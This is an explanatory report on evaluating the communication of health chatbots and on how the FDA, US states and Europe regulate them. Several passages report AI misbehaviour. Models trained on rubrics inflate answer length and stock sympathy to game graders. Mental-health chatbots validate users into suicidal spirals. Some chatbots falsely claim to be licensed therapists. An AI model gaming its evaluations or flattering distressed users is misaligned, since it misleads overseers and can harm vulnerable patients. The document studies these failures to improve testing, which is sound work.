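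OpenAI has since added HealthBench Professional, which tests help for clinicians rather than patients. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, reports that about a third of its examples come from physicians who were looking for weaknesses in the models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the launch scores: 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 alone and 43.7 for replies by physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access. Because the questions come from professionals, the physicians' lower score is not evidence about bedside manner.

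*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), published in November, gives more recent scores on this test and on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations from the original:

| Model | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41.2 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.0 | 57.8 |
| KMed-31B | 25.3 | 43.1 |

Averages like these can hide bad replies, which matters because a patient usually sees one reply and it may be a bad one. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* notes that in 2025, leading models' scores fell by a third when researchers looked at their worst performance.

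### MedPI and the trouble with high marks

In *MEDPI*, Fajardo V., Proniakin and colleagues (2026) test whole consultations and examine communication more closely. Nine models played the doctor in 7,097 conversations with 366 simulated patients, each with a medical record, memories and changing emotions. Judges built on Gemini 2.5 wrote an imaginary panel discussion of each conversation, then scored the conversation from 1 to 4 on up to 105 dimensions, depending on the type of consultation. These dimensions include acknowledging the patient's emotions sensitively, noticing confusion, fatigue or distress, giving information in pieces the patient can absorb, and pausing for the patient to respond.

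OpenAI's models scored highest in every broad area except communication. They and xAI's Grok-4 scored no more than 20% on pausing, managing questions and being concise. These weaknesses, which a single empathy score would not have shown, fit the earlier finding that chatbots ask too few questions and write too much.

Fajardo V. and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how well their judges agree with medical experts. The judges also marked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from their own family. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that models judging medical answers tend to prefer their own. Using judges from several developers would reduce this problem.

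Ratings are also less useful when nearly every conversation gets good marks. *DischargeBench* (2026) tests chatbots that explain discharge instructions to patients leaving hospital. Physicians and automated judges both gave most conversations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for qualities such as clarity and responsiveness. They agreed about the general standard, but the correlation between their rankings was only about 0.28. A hospital might be able to use such a test to identify a very poor chatbot, but not to determine which of two decent ones explains things better.

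### Rewarding length and stock sympathy

When developers train or choose models by a score, they tend to get whatever raises it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models against written criteria, and the models' answers got longer. The average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters in one experiment and from 2,067 to 3,444 on HealthBench. Longer answers met more of the criteria that asked for something to be present, but did no better on those that asked for something to be absent. They also made more factual claims, each of which could be wrong.

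HealthBench Professional takes off points for length, with this formula:

adjusted score = score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

The maximum score here is 1, and c is 0.0000294, so a 4,400-character answer loses about 0.07, or 7 points out of 100. *KMed-31B Technical Report* applies a larger penalty to HealthBench Hard, with c at 0.0000784. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and lost 16 points, which moved the model from ahead of both GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 to behind them.

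Developers can also adjust answer length to suit the penalty. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system that combines several AI agents. Its developers worked out which answer lengths scored best on HealthBench Professional and instructed the system to stay within 2,000 to 3,000 characters in most cases. The average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789, and the score rose. Most readers would probably welcome the shorter answers, but the developers chose the length from benchmark results, and a frightened patient might need an even shorter answer.

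Researchers disagree about whether judges reward length itself. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that doubling an answer's length moved it up by 1.3 places in the ranking, and by about 3 places in longer conversations. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) also found that longer answers to a question scored higher. But models that usually wrote about 230 characters had almost the same average score as models that usually wrote about 520 (0.875 and 0.868). The paper's explanation is that better answers tend to be longer because they cover more of the criteria. This is plausible for judges with precise criteria, though the answers in this study were very short.

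Criteria that reward only what a reply includes can do harm even when the judge has no bias towards length. An answer that lists every cause of a bladder mass would earn full marks for completeness but could still cause the anxiety that Ramaswamy feared. The criteria also need to cover what a reply should leave out or save for later.

Sympathy scores are just as easy to inflate. If a criterion asks whether the reply acknowledges the patient's fear, "I'm sorry you're going through this" will often pass, and a model trained on that criterion will learn to put the sentence in every reply. Developers could check for this by swapping replies between patients. A reply written for the woman with the mammogram should score much lower when judged as a reply to the roofer. If the empathy score barely changes, the judge is rewarding stock phrases.

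### Estimating how the client rates the alliance

An automated judge might also estimate how a patient would have answered a questionnaire, which would be useful because many patients never fill one in. In *CARE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a judge for therapeutic alliance. The name stands for Client-perceived Alliance Relationship Evaluator, and the judge is unrelated to the CARE questionnaire.

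The researchers used 793 text counselling sessions between human counsellors and 82 clients on a Chinese platform. The clients had rated the alliance after each session. GPT-4o drafted an explanation for every rating from the transcript, and two experienced counsellors corrected the drafts. The team then trained a small Llama model on the ratings and explanations, and tested it on clients it had not seen. The table shows how closely three sets of estimates followed the clients' own ratings:

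| Correlation with the client's rating | Goals | Tasks | Bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client's own counsellor | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o without special training | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| CARE | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

CARE did clearly better than the counsellors, even though they had taken part in the conversation. This is also a reason for caution about expert raters, since a professional's view of a session can be very different from the client's.

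CARE is still far from replacing the need to ask clients. Its correlation of 0.52 with clients' ratings accounts for about 27% of the variation in them. Its exact scores are weaker than its rankings. The average squared error was 1.00 for goals and 1.05 for tasks, barely better than the errors of about 1.04 and 1.12 from giving every session the average rating. It did better on the bond, with an error of 0.70 against about 0.86.

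CARE mistakenly inferred a high level of respect from one client's polite language, even though the client had arrived late and left early. It also gave too much weight to another client's praise for earlier counselling, although the client's answers then became shorter and shorter. Chatbot users also stay polite while losing interest, so a developer would want to combine such a model with simple records of who stopped replying. Li and colleagues tested CARE only on human counsellors, so it would need new ratings from chatbot users before anyone relied on it for chatbots.

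### Long conversations with simulated patients

Some failures develop over many messages. In *TherapyProbe*, Chandra, Navneet and Zhang (2026) tested three openly available mental health chatbots. These chatbots had given suitable crisis resources in 85% to 92% of cases when a single message mentioned suicide directly. A Llama model then played users whose distress and trust changed with each reply. A search program like those used in game-playing software tried different moves for these users, such as seeking validation or hinting at a crisis, and pursued the ones that led to failures.

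It found 67 distinct ways for conversations to go wrong. The most common, with 19, was a spiral of validation. In one example, a user first says that nothing seems to matter. A few messages later she thinks everyone would be better off without her, and the chatbot replies that her feelings are understandable. By the twelfth message she sees no point in continuing, and the chatbot tells her that her exhaustion is valid. A rater who saw only one of the early replies might rate it highly for empathy.

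The program was searching for failures, so the number 67 is not a failure rate. The model that detected them had an F1 of 0.71 against human labels and was worst at detecting when empathy had become mechanical. Three mental health practitioners reviewed 12 of the transcripts and agreed on 10 of them about whether there was cause for concern. But the researchers had chosen all 12 from conversations the model had flagged, so the review cannot show how many failures the model missed.

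Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, simulated whole courses of treatment for alcohol use disorder. They created 15 fictional patients who differed in their type of drinking problem and readiness to change. Gemini 2.5 Pro played each patient and updated ten ratings, including hopelessness, craving and confidence, after every message. After each session, the simulated patient filled in an alliance questionnaire, and the model then wrote a journal of the following week, including any relapse, dropout or suicide. The team planned 720 sessions but ran 369 because many simulated patients left treatment or died.

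| What treated the simulated patients | All harmful events | Severe psychological crises | Suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with minimal instructions | 217 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini told to use motivational interviewing | 262 | 2 | 1 |
| Character.AI's "Psychologist" | 268 | 13 | 4 |
| ChatGPT told to use motivational interviewing | 362 | 12 | 1 |
| A standard booklet about drinking | 489 | 4 | 4 |

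The transcripts are useful however one interprets the totals. In one, a patient described his mind as a torture machine, and Character.AI's chatbot accepted the description and reasoned with him as if it were true until he had lost hope. Developers can check their own products for the same pattern.

There are good reasons to doubt the totals, though. An ordinary education booklet caused more than twice as many harmful events as ChatGPT, but this may reflect how Gemini simulates people reading a booklet more than the effects of booklets themselves. A deliberately cruel chatbot, included as a check, drove every patient away after one session, so it recorded fewer self-harm crises than some of the others. Crisis counts therefore have to account for patients who leave.

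Steenstra and colleagues tried to validate their simulated patients. The patients' answers to a standard hopelessness questionnaire correlated at 0.97 with the hopelessness levels the researchers had assigned them. But the model had those levels in its instructions, so the correlation shows only that it followed them. Nine people with knowledge of treating addiction rated the patients 3.77 out of 5 for realism and 3.47 on whether they could pass for real. Neither check shows that a chatbot that harms simulated patients will harm real ones, and Bean's simulated users were a poor guide to real users.

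### Different patients, different scores

A test can also give misleading results for some groups. Emotional trust scores on Briones-Llamoctanta's scale are only partly comparable between men and women, because men and women with the same level of trust may answer some items differently. Two-thirds of MedPI's simulated patients are Asian and only six of the 366 are pregnant, so its averages do not reflect the patient mix of any real clinic. *TherapyProbe* lists phrases such as "I'm ready to go home", which can refer to death but which a chatbot may take literally.

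Translating a test may not be enough, since emergency numbers, available medicines and ideas about tactful speech differ between countries. Whatever the test, researchers should report each group's results separately. If a chatbot responds safely to 90% of 900 fluent English speakers and 50% of 100 people with limited English, its overall score is 86%, which hides the second group's much lower score.

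### Combining the scores

Suppose a clinic has to choose between two chatbots. The safety score is the share of dangerous situations that each one handled correctly.

| | Accuracy | Safety | Empathy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Chatbot B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

A has the higher mean score, but it mishandles 40 of every 100 dangerous situations, while B mishandles 15. Perfect empathy does not help the patients in those situations, and may even make them more likely to follow the bad advice. If the clinic first requires a safety score of at least 0.80, it will reject A and choose B.

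Giving safety more weight is a less dependable solution, because in any weighted average a high enough empathy score can offset some lack of safety. If accuracy and empathy share the remaining weight equally, B scores higher than A once safety counts for more than about 41% of the total. At 50%, B scores 0.825 and A scores 0.788. But at that weight, a third chatbot with perfect accuracy and empathy and a safety score of 0.75 would score 0.875, higher than both.

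If B's 0.85 came from only 100 test situations, its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.78 to 0.92, so the clinic could not be sure that B meets the 0.80 minimum. With 1,000 situations, the range would narrow to about 0.83 to 0.87. A minimum of 0.80 also allows a chatbot to fail one emergency in five, which is hard to defend, so a real clinic should probably require a much higher score.

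*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) applies a stricter rule to individual answers, in which any safety-critical error reduces the score to zero. An answer that makes nine good points but recommends a fatal dose scores zero. Averaging across answers can still obscure such errors, because a chatbot that gives 95 perfect answers and five fatal ones scores 0.95. Evaluations should therefore report the number of critical errors separately.

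Long checklists can dilute safety in the same way. *Standardizing and Scaffolding Health Care AI-Chatbot Evaluation* (2025) merges 11 earlier frameworks into 271 questions and treats safety, privacy and fairness as the foundation. Only 56 of the questions concern these three areas, so a score that counted every question equally would give them about a fifth of the weight.

### A test plan

For a chatbot that advises people like the roofer about new prescriptions, a sensible plan would use the cheap methods to find faults and the expensive ones to check whether the scores are meaningful.

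1. **Set the rules first.** Patients and clinicians write the criteria together, including what a reply should leave out. They fix the minimum safety score, for every patient group, before seeing any results, and keep some test cases secret from the developer.
2. **Search for failures.** Simulated patients hold thousands of long conversations with the chatbot, some ordinary and some designed to cause trouble. Judges from at least two developers mark the transcripts. Clinicians read every conversation the judges flag and a random sample of the rest, to see what the judges missed.
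3. **Check the judges.** At least two trained raters independently score a few hundred transcripts. The team rewrites or drops any criterion on which the raters cannot agree, and swaps replies between patients to catch stock sympathy.
4. **Test it with patients.** People with a new prescription are randomly assigned to the chatbot, to a second version that scored differently in step 2, or to the usual leaflet and pharmacist. Afterwards they fill in the CARE questionnaire and explain in their own words what they will do if they feel dizzy. In a separate exercise, with a full explanation at the end, they decide whether to accept a mixture of right and wrong advice.
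5. **Follow them up.** Three to six months later, the researchers look at pharmacy refills and blood pressure, and ask about falls, contact with the pharmacist and distress when the chatbot is unavailable.
6. **Keep the scores that predicted something.** If the version with the higher empathy score produced no better understanding and no more refills, the developer should stop training for that score. When a new model replaces the old one, the team repeats steps 2 and 3 before release and runs another patient trial if the results have changed much.

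The randomised comparison between versions in step 4 matters most for validity because it can show whether higher-scoring conversations lead to better results.

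## How regulators and laws treat communication quality

Whether anyone has to test a chatbot before patients use it depends mostly on what its maker sells it for. In US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices for safety and effectiveness, and has only recently begun to ask how well these devices communicate with patients.

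### When a chatbot is a medical device

FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records a public meeting in November 2025 at which Gioia Guerrieri explained how the agency sorts health software. Some software is not a device. Some is a device but carries so little risk that the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules. Everything else needs FDA review before it goes on sale.

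The FDA mostly doesn't regulate a product if it concerns general health or a healthy lifestyle and would do little harm if wrong, according to *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates* by Innolitics, a consultancy that takes companies through FDA review. A chatbot that suggests a breathing exercise after a stressful day probably qualifies, but one sold to treat depression does not. Another exemption covers software that advises health professionals who can check its recommendations themselves, so it excludes chatbots that advise patients directly.

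Regulation as a medical device brings much heavier duties. For digital therapies that don't use AI and supplement a patient's usual care, the FDA already requires software validation, a hazard analysis, labelling and well-controlled clinical trials.

General assistants are outside this system, since commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's purview (MedTech Dive, September 2026). If the roofer asks ChatGPT whether to take his lisinopril, it may give him the same answer as a product sold to manage blood-pressure treatment, but only that product's maker might have to show the FDA that its advice is safe.

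Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the November meeting that people use some products as mental health tools although companies market them as something else. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, called the line between wellness and treatment flawed because a vulnerable person can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes the wellness chatbot Ash, argued that existing FDA rules deal with the main risks. He said Ash repeatedly tells users that it cannot diagnose them.

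Zuckerman is right that a company decides its product's purpose in advance and that a conversation can move away from that purpose within minutes. But if the FDA regulated every chatbot that someone might tell about a bad day, it would have to review nearly all of them, and Zuckerman also thinks the agency is understaffed.

### The FDA's two risk axes

The FDA published its early thinking on 18 August 2026 in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy changes, and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in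 2019, and the main guidance documents took several more years.

The paper would place each function of a device on two axes. The activity axis, as Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes it, has four positions:

- information that does not direct the user, such as a score for the risk of heart disease
- information that directs an action, such as strongly worded advice to seek emergency care
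- action under a clinician's supervision
- fully autonomous action, such as prescribing a drug

The other axis measures how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the discussion paper's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust insulin, ranks high even though the device only provides information.

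The FDA would not consider directive advice less directive because a chatbot added "talk to your doctor." It would look at whole, realistic conversations, because a chat can start with facts and drift into telling the patient what to do. It might also rank functions for patients as riskier, since patients often cannot tell when an answer is wrong.

The roofer's conversation shows why the whole exchange matters. When the chatbot explains how many people get dizzy on lisinopril, it is giving information. If it then agrees that he should skip his tablets on days he works at height, it is directing him to do something that could harm him.

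Sending too many people to hospital would count against a device, as would sending too few. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that the FDA lists patient anxiety and reduced trust among the harms of unnecessary escalation. That list nearly covers what Ramaswamy feared for his patient with the bladder mass, though a chatbot can also frighten someone without sending them for care.

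### What the FDA would test about communication

The FDA is considering testing devices in two stages. The manufacturer would first put the finished product through benchmarks, somewhat like a doctor's board exam, and then confirm its performance in conditions closer to real care. Innolitics lists ten elements for the benchmarks, including communication and comprehension, which covers health literacy, empathy, coercive language and automation bias.

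That is a broader idea of good communication than most empathy ratings use. A reply would have to suit the patient's ability to understand it, and it could fail by putting pressure on her or by encouraging her to defer to a machine. Other elements cover related qualities:

| Element | What the FDA would probe | Quality it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Communication and comprehension | Health literacy, empathy, coercive language, automation bias | Emotional appropriateness, trust |
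| Recognising danger and escalating | Time taken to escalate, resistance to over-reassurance | Emotional appropriateness |
| Calibration and uncertainty | False confidence about contested or outdated information | Warranted trust |
| Gathering information | Follow-up questions, settling on an answer too early | Part of alliance |
| Robustness | Reworded questions, repeated runs, long conversations | Warranted trust |
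| Performance in subgroups | Dialects, accents, literacy levels | All of them |

The breezy reply to the woman with the mammogram could lose marks for over-reassurance even though all its facts are correct. But none of the ten elements specifically covers agreeing on goals, repairing a misunderstanding or avoiding emotional dependence. Manufacturers would also choose the elements that suit their device's purpose and risk, so some might not test communication at all.

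The paper describes five ways to confirm performance after the benchmarks. In increasing order of rigour, they are running the device on past patients' data, running it alongside real care with its answers hidden, testing it with actors who play patients, having clinicians judge real cases, and conducting a prospective study. The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study.

The less demanding methods leave much of communication untested. If the answers are hidden, patients cannot misunderstand them or be frightened by them. An actor can react to the answers but does not have to decide whether to take the tablets. A manufacturer could therefore pass without showing that real patients understood its chatbot. In Bean's experiment, users working with the models did far worse than the models alone, which suggests that these methods could miss serious problems.

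### What the FDA heard back

The FDA took comments until 19 October 2026 and received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the idea of two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. Without them, it argues, companies could describe similar products differently, and reviewers would have no common standard. It also fears that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design products around the categories instead of the risk.

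The Chamber also objects to the word "competency" because it implies a general, human-like ability. It wants the FDA to test specific tasks and record where a device is unreliable. This approach suits empathy, since a chatbot with a high average score can still be unsafe with a deluded or suicidal user. But the Chamber's example tasks, such as gathering information and identifying treatments, do not include explaining a result or checking that the patient understood it.

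It also opposes any presumption that tools for patients are riskier. A chatbot that collects questions for a future appointment is indeed much less dangerous than one that recommends changing a dose tonight. But Shekar's participants rated inaccurate AI advice about as highly as doctors' advice, so it is reasonable for the FDA to worry more when only the patient will check the answer.

Healthcare providers were more concerned about who is held accountable. Provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance because, they say, the makers are best placed to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The telemedicine lobbying group ATA Action also asked for manufacturer accountability and proposed joint federal and state "sandboxes", in which companies try out products under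 supervision (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

### The advisory committee on AI therapy

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee looked more closely at the relationship between patient and chatbot when it met on 6 November 2025. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the hypothetical product the committee discussed, a prescription chatbot that treats major depressive disorder in adults who are not in therapy. The patient in the example has repeatedly refused therapy but is willing to try software.

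Committee members saw benefits, especially for people in rural areas and others with little access to care. They wanted trials to include patients' own reports of how they were doing, measures of daily functioning, and a count of the dangerous situations the chatbot missed. They did not name therapeutic alliance as an outcome.

They also doubted that a waiting list was a good comparison. People on a waiting list know they are receiving no treatment, so almost any organised help may look effective by comparison. In the Swedish trial of online therapy, if the waiting list had been the only comparison, improvement that probably came from the exercises could have been attributed to the AI feedback.

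#### Labels and reminders

The committee agreed that a therapy chatbot should clearly tell users that it is not a human therapist. Members wanted labels to cover the chatbot's purpose and limits, the evidence that it works, what happens to users' data, and what to do in a crisis. They also wanted labels to warn against overuse. The committee suggested a one-tap button to connect users to more help, and discussed monitoring and limiting screen time.

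Several people at the meeting doubted that warnings achieve much. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association noted that people often ignore frequent alerts, though the question was about alerts on patient dashboards. Zuckerman thought patients who avoid therapy were unlikely to heed warnings either. Tom Maddox, a committee member, argued that reminders alone cannot overcome automation bias, so regulators might have to restrict what chatbots can do.

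Maddox's suggestion goes much further than a label. A label tells a patient that she is talking to a chatbot, but she may still believe a wrong dose. A rule that prevents the chatbot from recommending doses would protect her whether or not she reads the label.

#### Attachment

Members listed unhealthy parasocial (one-sided) relationships among the risks of letting people use such a chatbot without a clinician. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, had seen patients form these relationships with AI tools, which undermined their plans to spend more time with other people. Becker also warned of sycophancy and of models' inability to detect their own errors.

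Nicholas Jacobson, whose team developed Therabot, replied that users can be expected to bond with a mental health tool and that good design should direct the bond towards treatment instead of companionship. A regulator could turn this distinction into a test of whether a chatbot uses the bond for treatment, such as by praising a man for riding one stop on the train, or for companionship, such as by telling him it missed him.

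The committee was much more cautious about selling the product without a prescription. It was more comfortable with its use for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression, and wanted long, high-quality trials by independent investigators. It set an even higher standard for children and adolescents. The FDA does not have to follow this advice.

### Authorisations and pilots since

In September 2026, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none based on generative AI. But Innolitics reports that the agency had cleared an LLM-enabled product from UpDoc, a company that follows up with patients between visits, on 23 December 2025.

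The difference may be one of definition, since the department may not count UpDoc's product as a generative AI device. Innolitics describes the product as using an LLM for the conversation and a fixed protocol for the medical decisions, with a clinician supervising. However the department classifies it, the clearance is little evidence about chatbots whose LLM decides what to advise.

A pilot called TEMPO comes closer to the product the committee discussed. It lets companies collect data from real patients without first obtaining FDA authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent. Limbic's clinicians supervise every patient and can take over treatment, according to a separate article by Innolitics. Limbic excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, and frail patients over 80.

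These are sensible precautions for a pilot, but they exclude many of the people for whom an agreeable chatbot is most dangerous. Good results would not show that the voice agent was safe for someone with delusions or an eating disorder. The FDA also plans to work on guidance about clinical evidence for digital mental health devices this fiscal year.

### State laws on therapy and companion chatbots

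State legislatures have acted faster than the FDA. Illinois, Nevada and Utah passed laws on AI in mental health care in 2025. California has rules on companion chatbots, AI messages from clinics and false claims of holding a medical licence. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and Washington passed one in 2026.

| Law | Main requirements | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
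| Illinois, Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not let AI conduct it or detect clients' emotions | Who may give therapy |
| Nevada, Assembly Bill 406 | Companies may not present AI as able to provide mental health care | Identity |
| Utah, House Bill 452 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI, label advertisements and protect users' health data | Identity, privacy |
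| California, Assembly Bill 3030 | Clinics must label AI messages about a patient's health that no professional has reviewed | Identity |
| California, Assembly Bill 489 | AI may not imply that a licensed professional is giving the advice | Identity |
| California, Senate Bill 243 | Companion chatbots need a suicide protocol and must not pass as human; known minors get reminders to take breaks | Identity, safety, minors' overuse |
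| New York, AI companion law | Companions need a suicide protocol and must regularly remind users that they are not human | Identity, safety |
| Washington, House Bill 2225 | Similar duties, plus limits on manipulative techniques that prolong minors' emotional attachment | Identity, safety, minors' dependence |

Most of these laws govern what a chatbot is and what it does in an emergency. The cold reply and the steady one would be equally acceptable under them if both carried the required notice.

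A safety rule in Illinois can conflict with good communication. Clinicians begin communicating well by noticing signs of emotion, and the law forbids therapists from delegating this step to AI. The ban protects clients from software that misreads them, but it could also stop a therapist from using a tool that flags a worrying message overnight.

Disclosure rules affect trust only indirectly. A patient who knows she is talking to software may check its answers more carefully, or she may discount good advice, as Reis's participants did. Neither reaction depends on whether the answer is right. Utah's rules on advertising and data do more for warranted trust, because they address a company's reasons for misleading her.

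New York requires a reminder at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. This might interrupt someone who talks all night, but a person who confides in a companion chatbot for ten minutes every evening, and gradually stops calling friends, would never see a second reminder in the same conversation.

Washington's law addresses dependence most directly. Its examples of manipulative techniques include excessive praise meant to foster attachment and messages that make a young user feel guilty for leaving. These limits on tone are specific enough to check in a transcript. They protect only minors, although the adults in Kirk's trial also grew more attached to relationship-seeking chatbots.

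In 2026, Pennsylvania took legal action against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over chatbot characters that allegedly posed as licensed medical professionals. William Agnew, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the FDA's committee that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. A licensing case can stop such claims regardless of how kind or accurate the advice is, but it does not cover a chatbot that admits to being software and whose replies drive a patient to despair.

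### Europe, the UK and the WHO

The European Union's AI Act also requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI unless this is obvious. It goes further than most state laws by banning manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. A chatbot that used guilt to keep a patient talking until she missed her treatment might break that rule. Ordinary flattery probably would not, because a regulator would have to show that it distorted the patient's behaviour and caused significant harm.

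In European law, as in American law, the maker's intended purpose decides whether software is a medical device. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs an assessment by an outside body, and the AI Act then treats it as high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems take effect later than the disclosure rule and include human oversight. Designers must help overseers stay aware that they may rely on the system too much. This rule concerns warranted trust, but it protects the overseer's judgement more than the patient's.

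In 2025, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published guidance on when digital mental health technology counts as a medical device. That depends on the technology's purpose and on how much the software does. The guidance mainly covers classification and safety and sets no standard for tone.

The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models (AI models that can handle several kinds of data) discusses trust more openly. It warns about automation bias, manipulation of patients who use chatbots on their own, and damage to the relationship between patients and clinicians. The guidance is non-binding advice to governments and developers.

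### Whether tone is too subjective to regulate

A company could reasonably object that it cannot comply with a rule to be empathetic. Patients disagree about what they want, as did the caregivers, some of whom complained of coldness and others of too much warmth. Even communication experts agreed poorly on whether a supporter had shown understanding. If a company could lose its authorisation over such a judgement, it would probably add a sentence of sympathy to every reply.

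Medicine already examines clinicians on how they communicate, and the usual argument is that examiners who can fail a doctor for being dismissive can also fail a chatbot. Trainee general practitioners in the UK must pass a series of simulated consultations, in which examiners mark how they relate to the patient as well as their clinical decisions. Patricia Arean, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, similarly suggested to the FDA's committee that clinician credentialing could serve as a model, with reviews of transcripts or simulated conversations.

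The comparison has limits. The United States ended its own national exam of this kind, Step 2 Clinical Skills, in 2021, so American regulators have no current national test to borrow. Relying on an exam also means assuming that the candidate will behave much the same afterwards, which is safer for a doctor than for a chatbot, whose developer can replace its model overnight. And examiners usually see only a few consultations, while a chatbot may talk to millions of people, so even a failure too rare to appear in the exam could harm many of them.

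Regulators can regulate communication without scoring warmth. They can forbid particular failures, such as confirming a delusion, threatening a patient who wants to leave or telling someone with a suspicious finding to skip the biopsy. They can also test what patients understood. European law already requires drug companies to consult patients on whether a medicine's leaflet is clear and easy to use. Regulators could test a chatbot in a similar way, by asking people with a new prescription what they would do if they felt dizzy. The answers are easier to mark than whether the chatbot sounded caring.

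This approach would leave much of emotional appropriateness to developers. A reply could be clear and avoid every forbidden failure but still sound cold. That seems acceptable, because users can recognise coldness and choose another chatbot, while they are much less likely to recognise false reassurance.

### Who could set thresholds and monitor them

The FDA's paper does not set acceptance criteria, which *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) identifies as one of the paper's gaps. It does suggest that a device might have to perform as well as a panel of qualified clinicians or a median clinician in practice, according to *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (DHInsights, 2026).

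The median clinician may be a reasonable standard for diagnosis but would be far too low a standard for empathy in written messages. The clinicians in the Pennsylvania study seldom expressed empathy, even when patients gave them an opportunity. Many chatbots would easily exceed that standard and could still agree with everything the patient said. A panel's view of good care would be a better standard, especially if the panel included patients.

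Who runs the tests also matters, because manufacturers know their products best but want them to pass. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a possible role for independent third parties, who could run benchmarks, keep the test sets or judge the results. Keeping the questions from developers would make it harder to train a chatbot to the test. The Chamber of Commerce wants industry and standards bodies to help develop the methods, which is useful for technical detail but gives companies a say in how hard the tests will be.

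The FDA's paper describes three kinds of monitoring after release. The manufacturer would repeat the benchmarks, clinicians would review a sample of real conversations, and someone would check whether performance worsened as the patients or the model changed. The manufacturer could also agree on certain future changes with the FDA in advance, in a predetermined change control plan. The plan would not cover every unexpected change, because the supplier of the underlying model may change it without the manufacturer's involvement.

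The FDA asks whether good monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty before release. Innolitics, which sells the monitoring work that such a policy would require, strongly favours this. It argues that a premarket study captures one version of a model at one moment, and that its cost can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen took the opposite view at the committee meeting, warning that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates the problems later.

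Whether to test a chatbot's communication before release or monitor it afterwards should depend on the kind of failure. Dependence on a chatbot takes weeks to develop, so monitoring may be the only practical way to detect it across a large population. But tests with simulated patients can show within hours whether a chatbot encourages suicidal thinking, so this should be checked before real patients use it.

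The committee wanted companies to monitor patients' engagement, signs of overuse, symptoms and adverse events. Bradley Karlin of the federal research agency ARPA-H told the meeting that insurers worry about generative AI promoting engagement without clinical value. Engagement data alone cannot distinguish useful reliance from dependence. Having clinicians review a sample of conversations could help, as could a short survey asking patients whether they still see the people they used to see.

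There is no agreement on who should monitor medical chatbots. The FDA received more than 100 comments when it asked earlier about monitoring AI devices in general, Healthcare Dive reported. Patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring, and device companies wanted no new requirements. Jacobson told the committee that developers should test their systems continuously and the FDA should audit the process. Two speakers from MIT wanted companies to give independent researchers access to run their own tests.

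A workable arrangement would be for the FDA to decide which failures are unacceptable, an independent body to maintain the tests, and manufacturers to pay for monitoring and publish the results. Hospitals could check the chatbots they offer to patients. This arrangement would not cover the general assistants that most people use for health questions, unless Congress or the states extended similar duties to them or the FDA began to regulate their medical functions as devices.
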